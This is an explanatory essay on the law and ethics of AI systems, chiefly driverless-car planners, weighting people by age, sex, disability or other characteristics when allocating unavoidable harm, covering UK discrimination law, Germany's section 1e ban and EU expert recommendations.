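# Whether AI Systems May Lawfully Weight People by Personal Characteristics When Allocating Harm

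## How an AI system comes to weight people, and the legal tests for discrimination

Some AI systems determine who bears a risk of injury or death. A driverless car does this when its software picks a path past several people, and a hospital's triage program does it when it ranks patients for a scarce ventilator. Such a choice is a harm-allocation decision, whether it arises in an emergency or designers build it into everyday behaviour. Designers can let a personal characteristic, meaning a trait such as age, sex, skin colour or disability, affect the result. Most legal systems restrict unequal treatment based on some of these traits, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Yet a car that leaves more room for an old man with a stick also treats people unequally, and few would want to forbid that. The tests for telling lawful protection from unlawful discrimination come from disputes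 about schools, employers and swimming pools, and applying them to software that steers a car takes some effort.

### How a planner scores its options

Driving software detects the people and objects around the car, predicts where each will go, and compares the paths open to the car. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) describes the basic method of comparison, which is to multiply the magnitude of each bad outcome by its likelihood and add up the results for each action. In one of his examples, taken from a Google patent, a car waits behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and the software must decide whether to pull into the left lane. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives a penalty of 1. A rear collision in the left lane has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 per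 cent, which gives a penalty of 3. In these illustrative figures, the rear collision has the larger penalty, despite being less severe, because it is much more likely.

For harm to people, the sum looks like this:

score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a)

Here *a* is a possible action and *i* runs over the people it might affect. The term *p* is the probability that the car hits person *i*, and *h* is the severity of the injury on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Together they form the harm estimate. The term *w* is the value weight, a number that makes the same harm count for more or less depending on who suffers it. The planner takes the action with the lowest score. A working planner also includes other terms, such as one for travel time.

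Suppose a car's left path has a 0.3 probability of hitting one person, with a severity of 0.5, and its right path has a 0.2 probability of hitting another, with a severity of 0.6. If both people have equal weight, multiplying probability by severity gives the left path a score of 0.15 and the right path 0.12, so the car goes right. If the person on the right has a weight of 1.5, the right path scores 0.18 and the car goes left. Unweighted expected harm then rises by a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.15. The weight changes the car's choice here only if it is above 1.25. A modest weight therefore matters only when the paths have similar scores, and it could be in the code for a long time before anyone noticed its effect.

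Planners can work without personal weights. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tests one in simulation that bases severity on the angle and speed of the collision and on which parts of the vehicles meet. A planner can even treat severity as constant, and *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that it then has to compute only the probability of a collision. Leaving *w* out of the formula is equivalent to setting it at 1 for everybody, which is also a decision about whose harm counts, though an easier one to defend.

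### Four places where a characteristic can enter

A personal characteristic can affect the sum when the system detects a person, predicts their movement, estimates their injury, or values their harm. An effect at any of these four steps can produce the same swerve. The table starts from the example above and changes one number at a time.

| Where the characteristic enters | What changes | Left score | Right score | Car goes |
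|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | 0.15 | 0.12 | right |
| Detection | The system misses the person on the left | 0 | 0.12 | left |
| Movement | Collision probability on the right rises from 0.2 to 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.156 | left |
| Injury | Severity on the right rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.16 | left |
| Value | Weight on the right rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | left |

If the training data contain too few people of one kind, the software may classify them less accurately without anyone deciding that it should, a problem that Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, call statistical bias. The error then affects the car's later calculations. Goodall imagines a car that detects a pedestrian on the pavement with 90 per cent confidence and estimates a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road. Multiplying these gives 63 per cent. If the detector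 had only 60 per cent confidence for people who look like her, the result would fall to 42 per cent, and the car would have less reason to slow down.

Knowing a person's traits can make predictions of movement and injury more accurate. A small child is more likely than an adult to dart into the road. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old vehicle occupant was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman 28 per cent more likely than a man. Using such an estimate lowers total harm if it is correct, but that does not make the result fair. For example, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only minimises injury, will always hit the one wearing a helmet.

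Valuing harm differs in kind, because no measurement could confirm or refute the number assigned. Germany forbids valuing lives differently by personal characteristics. A system may also give people different weights without anyone explicitly assigning them. Lim and Taeihagh describe a manufacturer that makes its cars more cautious in rich districts, because American damages for a death can depend on the income that the victim's dependants lose. The manufacturer's effort to limit damages would then give residents of poor districts a lower weight.

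Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, connect this arithmetic to the law. They model a decision as the choice of the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function rates each outcome and a prediction model estimates its probability. A protected characteristic can affect either component. A utility function that differs between groups resembles what economists call taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker prefers one group to another. Predictions that differ between groups resemble statistical discrimination, in which group averages stand in for facts about the individual. In this framework, value weights belong to the utility function, while detection, movement and injury belong to the prediction model. The legal treatment of driverless cars, insurance and triage depends largely on this distinction,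 which a bystander who sees only the swerve cannot draw without someone examining the software.

### Routine driving allocates most of the risk

Public debate has focused on dilemma situations, the rare emergencies in which harm to at least one person is unavoidable. But on every trip a car must also choose its speed, its lane position, and how much room to leave the car in front and pedestrians, and each choice carries a small risk of a crash. Goodall describes a second patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car shifts towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked to accept the extra risk.

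The risk that a planner shifts in this way is not always trivial. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and highway driving under three settings: the planner counted only the risk to its own car, only the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with counting only the car's own risk, using the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Counting only the risk to others did worst overall, because it exposed the car to a great deal of risk for little further gain to others. These settings distinguish people only by whether they are in the car, not by personal characteristics, but the same method could easily weight risk by age or sex.

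A small difference in how a car treats people becomes a pattern when a whole fleet repeats it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service to the public in three more American cities in September 2026, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-November it was giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, though it had paused driverless freeway trips nationwide after California barred them (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A human driver who crowds cyclists endangers the cyclists on one route, but Lim and Taeihagh warn that when a whole fleet runs the same preference, the same groups may bear extra risk everywhere, and the pattern is hard to detect because each manoeuvre looks harmless.

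### Direct discrimination

Discrimination law does not prohibit all unfair treatment. In Britain it binds government, employers, landlords and providers of goods and services, and it covers a closed list of nine characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects applicants because they own an Android phone. This may be unfair, but it is not unlawful under UK law, because the list includes neither income nor spending habits. Whether such laws bind the operator of a car in its dealings with a pedestrian is a separate and difficult question.

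Under section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. The American concept of disparate treatment is narrower and requires either discriminatory intent or openly applying different rules to different groups.

The UK Supreme Court clarified the meaning of "because of" in *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), which applied an earlier statute with similar wording. JFS, a Jewish school with more applicants than places, gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, which depended on whether the office recognised the mother as Jewish. The school refused a boy whose mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. A majority of the court found direct racial discrimination, although Lord Phillips, the court's president, was careful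 not to criticise the school on moral grounds. He considered only which facts had determined the decision and treated the school's motive for relying on them as irrelevant.

He drew on two older cases. Birmingham had fewer grammar school places for girls than for boys, so girls needed higher marks to get in. The council presumably wanted to admit pupils on merit, but it still lost. Eastleigh let pensioners swim free to help people on reduced incomes. Women reached pensionable age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay when his wife did not, and that council also lost. Lord Goff had explained in the Birmingham case why a good motive cannot be a defence. If it could, an employer could justify discriminating against women because customers preferred it, because it saved money or because it avoided controversy. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could not defend a weight for sex or race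 by showing that its buyers or the public wanted one.

Direct discrimination covers less favourable treatment even where the groups do differ in risk, so accuracy does not excuse it either. For this reason, the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex. Driving software might rate women's injuries as more severe because women die more often in comparable crashes. If that estimate sent the car towards a man, he could argue, on the wording of section 13, that the operator had treated him less favourably because of his sex. Sargeant and Magnusson think that using a protected characteristic may be lawful where it improves accuracy and leaves nobody in a protected group worse off, but note that the UK has no legal guidance on the point. They say that in the United States a legitimate and non-discriminatory justification can excuse disparate treatment.

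The law protects some characteristics more strictly than others. Section 13 lets a defendant justify direct discrimination by age, and only by age, if the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Age is often a real indicator of health or the ability to drive, and everyone who lives long enough passes through all of its stages. Lord Phillips, by contrast, found it hard to imagine a justification for discriminating against a racial minority, since prejudice or ill will almost inevitably lies behind it. A non-disabled person cannot complain merely because disabled people receive better treatment, since disabled people often need different treatment to end up equal. A man also cannot complain of special treatment for women in connection with pregnancy or childbirth. If the Act applied to value weights, a weight for race would be unlawful outright, whereas a weight for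 age would be subject to the proportionality test.

### Indirect discrimination and the proportionality test

A rule that mentions no protected characteristic can still put a group at a disadvantage. This is indirect discrimination, and the nearest American equivalent is disparate impact. For example, a shop that requires all staff to be tall enough to reach the top shelf excludes more women than men. The rule does not have to disadvantage every woman, and claimants do not have to show why the disadvantage arises. The *Equality Act 2010 Code of Practice* treats the intention behind the rule as irrelevant, as it does for direct discrimination. Unlike in direct discrimination, the shop may keep its rule if it can justify it.

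Under the test, the defendant must have a legitimate aim that answers a real need, and the rule must be suited to that aim and reasonably necessary for it. A court then weighs the need against the seriousness of the harm to the group and asks whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Sargeant and Magnusson add that the alternative may be to do without the algorithm, and that comparing one model with another should not be enough for the defendant.

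A self-driving car might keep a longer distance behind heavy vehicles because collisions with them do more damage. Goodall observes that this could lead to more crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners tend to be poorer. Poverty is not a protected characteristic in Britain, so a claimant would have to show that the rule disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. The operator would answer that avoiding severe crashes is a legitimate aim, which it surely is. The dispute would then be about whether the car could have kept the longer distance behind every vehicle, even though the ride would be slightly slower.

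A difference in predictions between groups may reflect a real difference or a modelling error caused by poor data. Sargeant and Magnusson define the error as the predicted probability minus the true one, and propose that its average should be the same for every protected group once legitimate features are held equal. Suppose elderly pedestrians step off the kerb 30 per cent of the time and younger ones 20 per cent, but the software predicts 40 and 20. Ten points of the predicted gap are real and ten are the developer's error. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that the law may accept the real difference, but that the error exposes the developer to liability, and that a court would look at what the developer did to test for it and reduce it. The true probability is never fully known, so the measure is more useful in practice as a guide to building a system than as proof in court.

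### Help for disadvantaged groups

Positive action means treating a disadvantaged group better to offset its disadvantage. In the JFS case, Lord Phillips accepted that preferring a minority may be justified but is still direct racial discrimination against everyone else, and he suggested that this might be a defect in the law. Parliament partly relaxed this rule the following year in section 158 of the Equality Act, which permits proportionate measures that help people who share a protected characteristic to overcome a disadvantage connected with it, or that meet their particular needs. A designer who wanted to give more protection to people of a certain age or sex would have to identify such a disadvantage and keep the measure proportionate to it.

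The law goes further for disabled people by requiring employers and service providers to make reasonable adjustments, such as installing a doorbell where a ramp is impossible. The Isle of Man Government's *Types of discrimination (prohibited behaviours)*, which explains a statute on the British model, states that an employer's duty depends on whether it knows, or should know, of the disability. Service providers must plan for different kinds of disability before a disabled person arrives, so an operator of driverless taxis could not wait for a complaint before considering wheelchair users.

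### Wheelchairs, walking frames and other proxies

Deleting age and disability from the data does little to rule out discrimination, because other features can act as proxies for them. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) ask how closely a proxy is tied to the protected characteristic and whether the system uses it with significant influence on the outcome. For example, a camera image may reveal skin colour without the software relying on it. If the tie is close enough and the system uses the proxy to someone's disadvantage, the law treats the proxy as the characteristic itself, and the case becomes one of direct discrimination.

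British and European courts differ on how closely a criterion must be tied to a protected characteristic. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The pension-age criterion at the Eastleigh pool met this test because only men had to pay as a result of it, even though most men were not between 60 and 64. The European Court of Justice requires an "inextricable link", which can be looser. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, although some people wear such signs for political reasons. But the court refused to treat a person's country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

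Wheelchair use probably fails the British test, because someone with a broken leg may use a wheelchair for six weeks without being disabled under the Equality Act, which requires a long-term impairment. The European test looks more promising for a claimant, since many users would not be in a wheelchair but for their disability. Both conclusions are inferences from cases that did not involve roads. The gap matters less than it seems in Britain, since section 15 of the Act, reproduced in LAG's *Introduction and statutory machinery*, covers unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, such as using a wheelchair. The defendant can justify the treatment as proportionate, or show that it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have known. The second defence would seem implausible if the operator's software had labelled the object ahead as a wheelchair.

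A walking frame is associated with both age and disability but matches neither exactly. If the car gives its user extra room, a non-disabled pedestrian has no claim of direct disability discrimination. A younger pedestrian could complain of age discrimination, but the user's slower pace and greater frailty are good grounds for arguing that the extra room is proportionate. If the software instead discounts the user's injuries because few years of life are at stake, the operator has to justify the discount. Features can also form a proxy in combination when none of them is a proxy alone. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls, where attendance reveals little about a person's sex unless the person is old enough to have attended before the change. Software that combined a frame, a slow gait and grey hair might similarly estimate a person's age almost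 as well as if it had their date of birth.

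## Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has specifically prohibited the software in driverless cars from weighting people by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. The rule originated with an ethics commission whose members could not fully agree on when the number of lives at risk may factor into what a car does.

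### The Ethics Commission and its rules

Alexander Dobrindt, then the federal transport minister, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The 13 other members included lawyers, philosophers and engineers, as well as a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motorists' club ADAC, the chairman of the consumer organisations, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. A working group led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf dealt with unavoidable harm. The members test-drove experimental cars and heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemma situations.

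In June 2017 the commission presented 20 rules, which the transport ministry published as *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017). Several of them provide background for rule 9. Under rule 5, manufacturers should prevent dilemmas from arising by making cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, meaning people not enclosed in a vehicle. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. According to rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later consider the circumstances and find the driver not culpable. A programmer has to decide in advance, without knowing those circumstances, so the commission thought such judgments could not simply be turned into code.

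Rule 9 concerns accidents that the car can no longer avoid. It strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", listing age, gender and physical or mental constitution. This covers favourable as well as unfavourable treatment, so a car may not spare a child because of the child's age. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means a car may not kill one person to save two. It then allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems at first to contradict the ban on offsetting.

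Under the last sentence of rule 9, those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not. Passengers in a driverless car take part, unlike someone on a bench beside the road. It is less clear whether a pedestrian crossing the road does, and the commission did not define the term. The commission also did not oblige passengers to die for others. It discussed a car on a hillside road that meets children at play and could spare them only by driving over a cliff, but did not say what the car should do. A human driver could choose to accept death. The commission argued that if a programmer fixed the answer beforehand, the person in the car would lose that choice to an outsider, or even to the state.

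### Why numbers may count when ages may not

The commission reconciled general harm reduction with the ban on offsetting by considering the moment of programming, when nobody knows who will be in the accident. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, then at that moment it is in the interest even of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand and protects everyone else.

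Suppose four people are assigned at random to four places, one on the left and three on the right, and a car must hit one side. If the car is programmed to pick a side at random, each person has a 50 per cent chance of being hit. If it is programmed to always hit the side with fewer people, each person's chance falls to 25 per cent, which is the chance of being the one on the left, so all four would vote for the second program.

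If a system must harm either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, choosing at random gives each a 50 per cent risk. Giving enough weight to youth lowers the younger person's risk to zero and raises the older person's to 100 per cent, and the older person knows this when the manufacturer installs the software. The commission did not discuss this case, but its condition that everyone benefit equally explains why an argument for considering the number of people harmed does not extend to weighting them by age, sex or disability.

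Hardly any real program would meet the condition of benefiting everyone equally, even if it considered only the number of people at risk. Someone who usually cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who takes the bus, so a program that favors the larger group lowers the bus passenger's risk by more.

The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. Its members hesitated over accidents in which several people are already in immediate danger, as when a car skids towards a crowd and can only influence how many people it hits. Requiring the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them in such cases, but they reached no consensus and recommended further study. The disagreement recorded in the report is about the number of people harmed.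 The report gives little separate argument for the ban on weighing personal features beyond the equal standing of every individual.

### The Aviation Security Act judgment

The commission's main legal authority was a Federal Constitutional Court judgment of 15 February 2006 on hijacked aircraft. The court declared void section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act of 2005, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon against people on the ground. It found that the federation had no power to use the armed forces in this way. It also found that the state would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects of an operation to rescue others, violating their right to life and their human dignity. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable.

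The government's side had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects human life equally, however long it will last. If having only minutes left does not reduce that protection, it is hard to see how the state could let a car value a 70-year-old's life below a child's. The court also dismissed as unrealistic the idea that anyone who boards a plane consents to being shot down. It saw no violation of dignity where only the hijackers were on board, because they would be answering for their own conduct, which can therefore matter even though personal characteristics cannot.

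The BMVI report acknowledges that the judgment is controversial among constitutional lawyers and in ethics, but holds that lawmakers should follow it. It treats programming a car in advance as a different case because the victims are still unknown. This distinction is somewhat weak, because Section 14(3) was also a general rule for unknown people, and its supporters could have claimed that it made every citizen a little safer. The difference must lie in how the rule is applied. Under Section 14(3), an official would have considered a particular plane and ordered the deaths of the people inside, whereas nobody makes a second decision in a driverless car. Shooting down a plane also almost certainly kills everyone in it, while a swerve usually shifts a risk from one person to another.

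Article 3 of the Basic Law also guarantees equality. Its third paragraph forbids the state to favour or disfavour anyone because of sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, or religious or political opinions. It also forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the court relied on this provision in its 2021 decision on medical triage. Age is not on the list, so it falls under the general principle of equality in the first paragraph, which leaves more room to justify unequal treatment. The case against weighting people by age therefore rests mainly on dignity, while weighting them by race or sex would also conflict with Article 3. Because Article 3 forbids only disadvantage on grounds of disability, it leaves more room for helping disabled people than rule 9 does.

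### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

An ethics report binds nobody. The ban became law through *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, which parliament passed in the same year. It permits cars without a driver in approved operating areas if their equipment meets a list of requirements. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, the car must comply with the traffic rules that apply to driving, and it must have an accident-avoidance system that

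- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) considers the importance of the legal interests at stake when it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life as the highest priority; and
- (c) provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale") when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The explanatory memorandum presents the clause as a response to the Ethics Commission. It derives the constitutional requirements primarily from human dignity and the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2), and does not mention equality at this point. It lists age, sex and physical or mental constitution only as examples, so the ban also covers other characteristics, such as skin colour. The government wanted a general framework for the people who set the software's parameters, and did not try to regulate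 individual dilemmas because any catalogue of them would have gaps.

The Act adopted only part of rule 9. Section 1e does not ban offsetting victims or protect people who are uninvolved. The number of people on each side is not a personal characteristic, so (c) does not stop a car from counting them, and the aim of reducing harm in (a) arguably supports doing so. Germany thus enacted the least controversial part of rule 9 and left the disputed part to the constitution.

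A year later, the transport ministry filled one gap with *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the ordinance on approving and operating these cars. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of others, it may not rank the others' protection below that of the occupants. This is weaker than the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people, because it requires only that the protection of others rank no lower than that of the occupants.

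Parliament has since amended section 1e without changing the ban. The government's proposal of January 2026, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), allows a car to operate with a European type approval instead of a German operating permit. *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundestag, 2026) lists the changes parliament made before adoption, none of which concern section 1e. The act dates from 12 May 2026. The European approval can replace only one of the four conditions that a car must meet. Another condition is still that the car has the equipment prescribed in subsection 2, so under the section's wording the ban also applies to cars with a European approval, although EU law may limit how far Germany can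 require this.

### How far the ban reaches

The clause applies only when the danger is unavoidable, meaning the car can only choose whom to endanger, and there is a human life on each side. Most driving meets neither condition. A car that keeps half a metre further from one cyclist than from another has many alternatives, and the risk on either side is tiny. The ordinance requires the car to apply section 1e(2) no. 2 whenever it weighs risks to avoid a collision, but the clause's two conditions still apply. A manufacturer that made its cars drive slightly closer to men than to women on every journey would probably not infringe (c), but it would have to defend this under (a), the ordinary traffic rules and general discrimination law. The approval authority would have to respect Article 3.

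It is less clear whether the statute covers injuries. Danger to life is broader than death, and almost any collision between a car and a pedestrian at town speed would qualify. But a car moving at walking pace in a car park might have to bump into one of two people, either of whom might break a wrist. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between them by personal characteristics, because it applies to every unavoidable accident, whereas Section 1e(2) no. 2(c) mentions only lives. The memorandum's reference to physical integrity supports a wider reading of the section, and a court might well adopt one, but that would stretch the section's wording.

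The word "further" is also unclear, because the memorandum does not specify what the forbidden weighting would be additional to. It most naturally refers back to (b): the car ranks life above property, and stops ranking once there are lives on both sides. On this reading, a value weight for age is plainly unlawful. Whether the car may use age to estimate harm is less clear. A developer could argue that predicting an injury is different from valuing a person, and that (a) requires accurate predictions. But the clause prohibits weighting by personal characteristics whatever the purpose, and frailty is surely part of the "physical constitution" that the memorandum mentions. The stricter reading seems better in a true dilemma, because otherwise a developer could reintroduce the forbidden weight as part of the severity estimate.

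The clause is also hard to apply to software that learns to drive from examples. It addresses systems that "provide for" a weighting, which suggests a design decision. If a network treats older people worse because of its training data, nobody has provided for that weighting in the usual sense of the phrase.

The ban also applies to only some automated cars. Section 1e covers cars that need no driver within their operating area, which engineers call Level 4. Section 1a covers Level 3, where a driver may look away but must take over on request. In *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), parliament's research service lists the six abilities that section 1a requires, and the list does not include a ban on weighting. This gap matters little for now, since Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems. The ordinance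 also lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the cars, exempt test vehicles from section 1e. The authority could hardly use this power to approve weighting people by age, because it must follow the constitution during tests too.

### The duty of care towards children and older people

German law has long required drivers to make some of the distinctions that the ban excludes. Under section 3(2a) of the Road Traffic Regulations, drivers must rule out any danger to children, people in need of help and older people, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. This duty is a form of vulnerability-based weighting, which gives more protection to people who are more likely to be hit or badly hurt. It depends on age and frailty, much like the examples in the government's memorandum.

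Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires a driverless car to comply with the traffic rules for driving, and therefore to take special care around a child. It also forbids the car to give the child's life more weight. A car that could not tell a child from an adult would struggle to take that care. According to the 2021 memorandum of the Bundesregierung, if a car cannot follow the traffic rules in certain places, the authorities must leave those places out of its operating area. A street outside a primary school would be an obvious candidate for exclusion. The ordinance also requires cars to recognise and obey the special demands on speed near schools and at bus stops.

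The two rules are compatible because they usually apply at different moments and affect other people differently. A car that slows down for a child delays its passengers by a few seconds and makes any nearby adults safer too. In a dilemma, the car can give the child extra protection only by endangering someone else. Some cases fall in between, such as when a car on a narrow street moves left to give a child more room and comes closer to a cyclist on the other side. Section 3(2a) names speed and readiness to brake first, which suggests that the car should slow down and keep its distance from both.

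On their wording, the three texts apply as follows.

| Situation | Rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e(2) no. 2(c) | Section 3(2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing speed and distance in ordinary traffic | does not apply | does not apply | requires extra care for children, older people and those needing help |
| Unavoidable choice between two minor injuries | forbids distinction by personal features | silent | gives no ranking between victims |
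| Unavoidable choice between two lives | forbids distinction by personal features | forbids weighting by personal characteristics | gives no ranking between victims |

### A child, an adult and one car

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h on a street where a seven-year-old is standing at the kerb. If the car starts to brake half a second after a person steps out, and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. When the child runs out 12 metres ahead, a car that has kept its speed hits the child at about 38 km/h, while a car that has slowed to 30 km/h stops with more than three metres to spare. Section 3(2a) requires the lower speed, which prevents the dilemma in this case.

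Suppose instead that the child runs out only six metres ahead. Even the slower car would reach that point at about 23 km/h, which is fast enough to kill. It could swerve left, towards an adult crossing from the other side. The software estimates the chance of hitting the child at 0.5, because the child may get clear, and the chance of hitting the adult at 0.6. With a severity of 0.4 for both, the path ahead scores 0.20 and the path to the left 0.24, so the car brakes in its lane.

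If the developer has given children a value weight of 1.5, the path ahead scores 0.30 and the car swerves into the adult. Section 1e(2) no. 2(c) forbids this weighting. The duty in section 3(2a) to exclude any danger to children does not lift the ban, because it comes from a ministerial regulation, which cannot override an act of parliament, and the Act has the more specific rule for this situation. If the adult were 80 and walked with a stick, section 3(2a) would protect both people, so it would give no basis for choosing between them.

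The car would also swerve if the software rated the child's injury as more severe, at 0.5 instead of 0.4, since the path ahead would then score 0.25. Whether this is lawful depends on how "weighting" is read, which is disputed. A third developer might leave severity alone but predict that a running child will keep going, which raises the chance of a collision from 0.5 to 0.65 and the score to 0.26. This is the easiest of the three to defend, because the ordinance requires cars to predict how the people they detect will move. It would be even easier to defend if the prediction relied on the child's speed and direction rather than age.

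Removing personal characteristics from the sum still leaves a conflict that Section 1e does not resolve. If the chance of hitting the adult is 0.4, the left path scores 0.16, and the unweighted sum now favors swerving. Swerving also seems consistent with the aim of reducing harm in (a). But the car would then endanger someone who was not at risk from it in order to spare someone who was, and the commission prohibited offsetting one victim against another.

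### Who would find out

To get an operating permit, a manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its cars meet the requirements of section 1e(2). The ordinance lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority demand access to software and algorithms, and the authority must withdraw the permit if the cars no longer comply. An inspector who looked for an explicit table of weights would easily find it.

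Investigators would learn much less from an individual accident. The 2021 bill requires the car's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration and software version, after accidents and near misses. The list does not include how the car classified the people around it or which other paths it evaluated. Investigators could show that the car swerved and which software it was running, but they would have to reconstruct why it swerved.

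Victims also have little need to ask whether a car weighted people by personal characteristics, because an injured pedestrian would normally receive compensation without proving it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a vehicle's keeper is liable for the harm it causes whether or not anyone was at fault, and that the victim can claim directly from the insurer. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 cars had reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026, so the courts have had few opportunities to interpret the clause.

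### Objections to the ban

Ignoring frailty can lead to more deaths. Suppose a collision would kill a frail pedestrian 60 per cent of the time and a robust one 20 per cent of the time. A car that may not consider this difference, and so hits each of them equally often, would kill 400 people in 1,000 such accidents, while one that always hits the robust person would kill 200. This is a serious objection to the ban, and a European expert group later took a more favourable view of extra protection for vulnerable road users. But robust people would then bear all the added risk, and the program would fail the commission's test of equal benefit. The car would also have to judge frailty from a camera image in a fraction of a second. Lower speeds protect frail people without aiming the car at anyone else, and section 3(2a) already requires them.

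The argument about age is different because everyone who is old has been young. If cars always favoured the young, each person would be safer early in life and less safe later, and many might accept that trade. The calculation with the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old would then look too simple, because it compares two people at one moment rather than over their whole lives. One practical objection is that people who are already 70 when the software arrives would face the added risk without having had the earlier benefit. A constitutional objection is that a court that refused to discount the lives of passengers with minutes to live is unlikely to discount the lives of pensioners. The constitutional objection will not persuade someone who thinks the court was wrong about the passengers.

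It is also not obvious that a weight violates human dignity by turning the adult on the left into a mere object. Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a car to stop it uses that person as a tool, but a swerve does not depend on the adult being there, and the outcome would be better if the road were empty. The hijacked passengers' presence did nothing to help the people on the ground either, yet the court still found a violation. In the court's view, the state denies people their own worth when it disposes of their lives for the sake of others, whether or not it has a use for them. A numerical discount on a class of people comes close to that, particularly if a public authority has approved the number.

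The Act excludes one criterion but does not specify how to choose when the remaining ones are evenly balanced, and manufacturers have complained about this gap. The government accepted it when it decided against regulating individual dilemmas. Braking hard in the lane is the most defensible default, because it does not steer the car toward anyone outside its existing path. A developer who adopts this default must still decide how much lower the risk on another path must be before the car leaves its lane, and neither the Act nor the ordinance gives a figure.

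## The European Union's expert advice and vehicle rules on vulnerable road users

Germany's ban applies to emergencies in which a car cannot avoid endangering someone. The European Commission's expert group on driverless cars began with ordinary traffic, where some groups already suffer more than their share of harm. Its 14 members came from ethics, law, philosophy and automated driving, and worked from June 2019 to June 2020. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) makes 20 recommendations, some of which deliberately go beyond the German commission's guidelines by treating driverless cars as a way to correct inequalities on the road. The recommendations are not binding, but in 2022 the EU adopted a legal ban on weighting people by personal characteristics and, in the same short passage, an instruction to consider how vulnerable they are.

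### Measuring who suffers too much

Recommendation 5 starts with a measurement. Researchers take a group's share of the harm on the roads and divide it by the group's share of road use, which the experts suggest counting in hours:

harm-to-exposure ratio = share of harm ÷ share of exposure

A group with a ratio of 1 suffers harm in proportion to the time it spends on the road. If cyclists account for 10 per cent of deaths and 4 per cent of the hours spent on the road, their ratio is 2.5. Where cars are involved in many of those deaths, policymakers may require manufacturers to show how their vehicles will lower the ratio. A car could slow whenever it detects a cyclist, or give the cyclist more space even if this leaves less space for road users who are less vulnerable.

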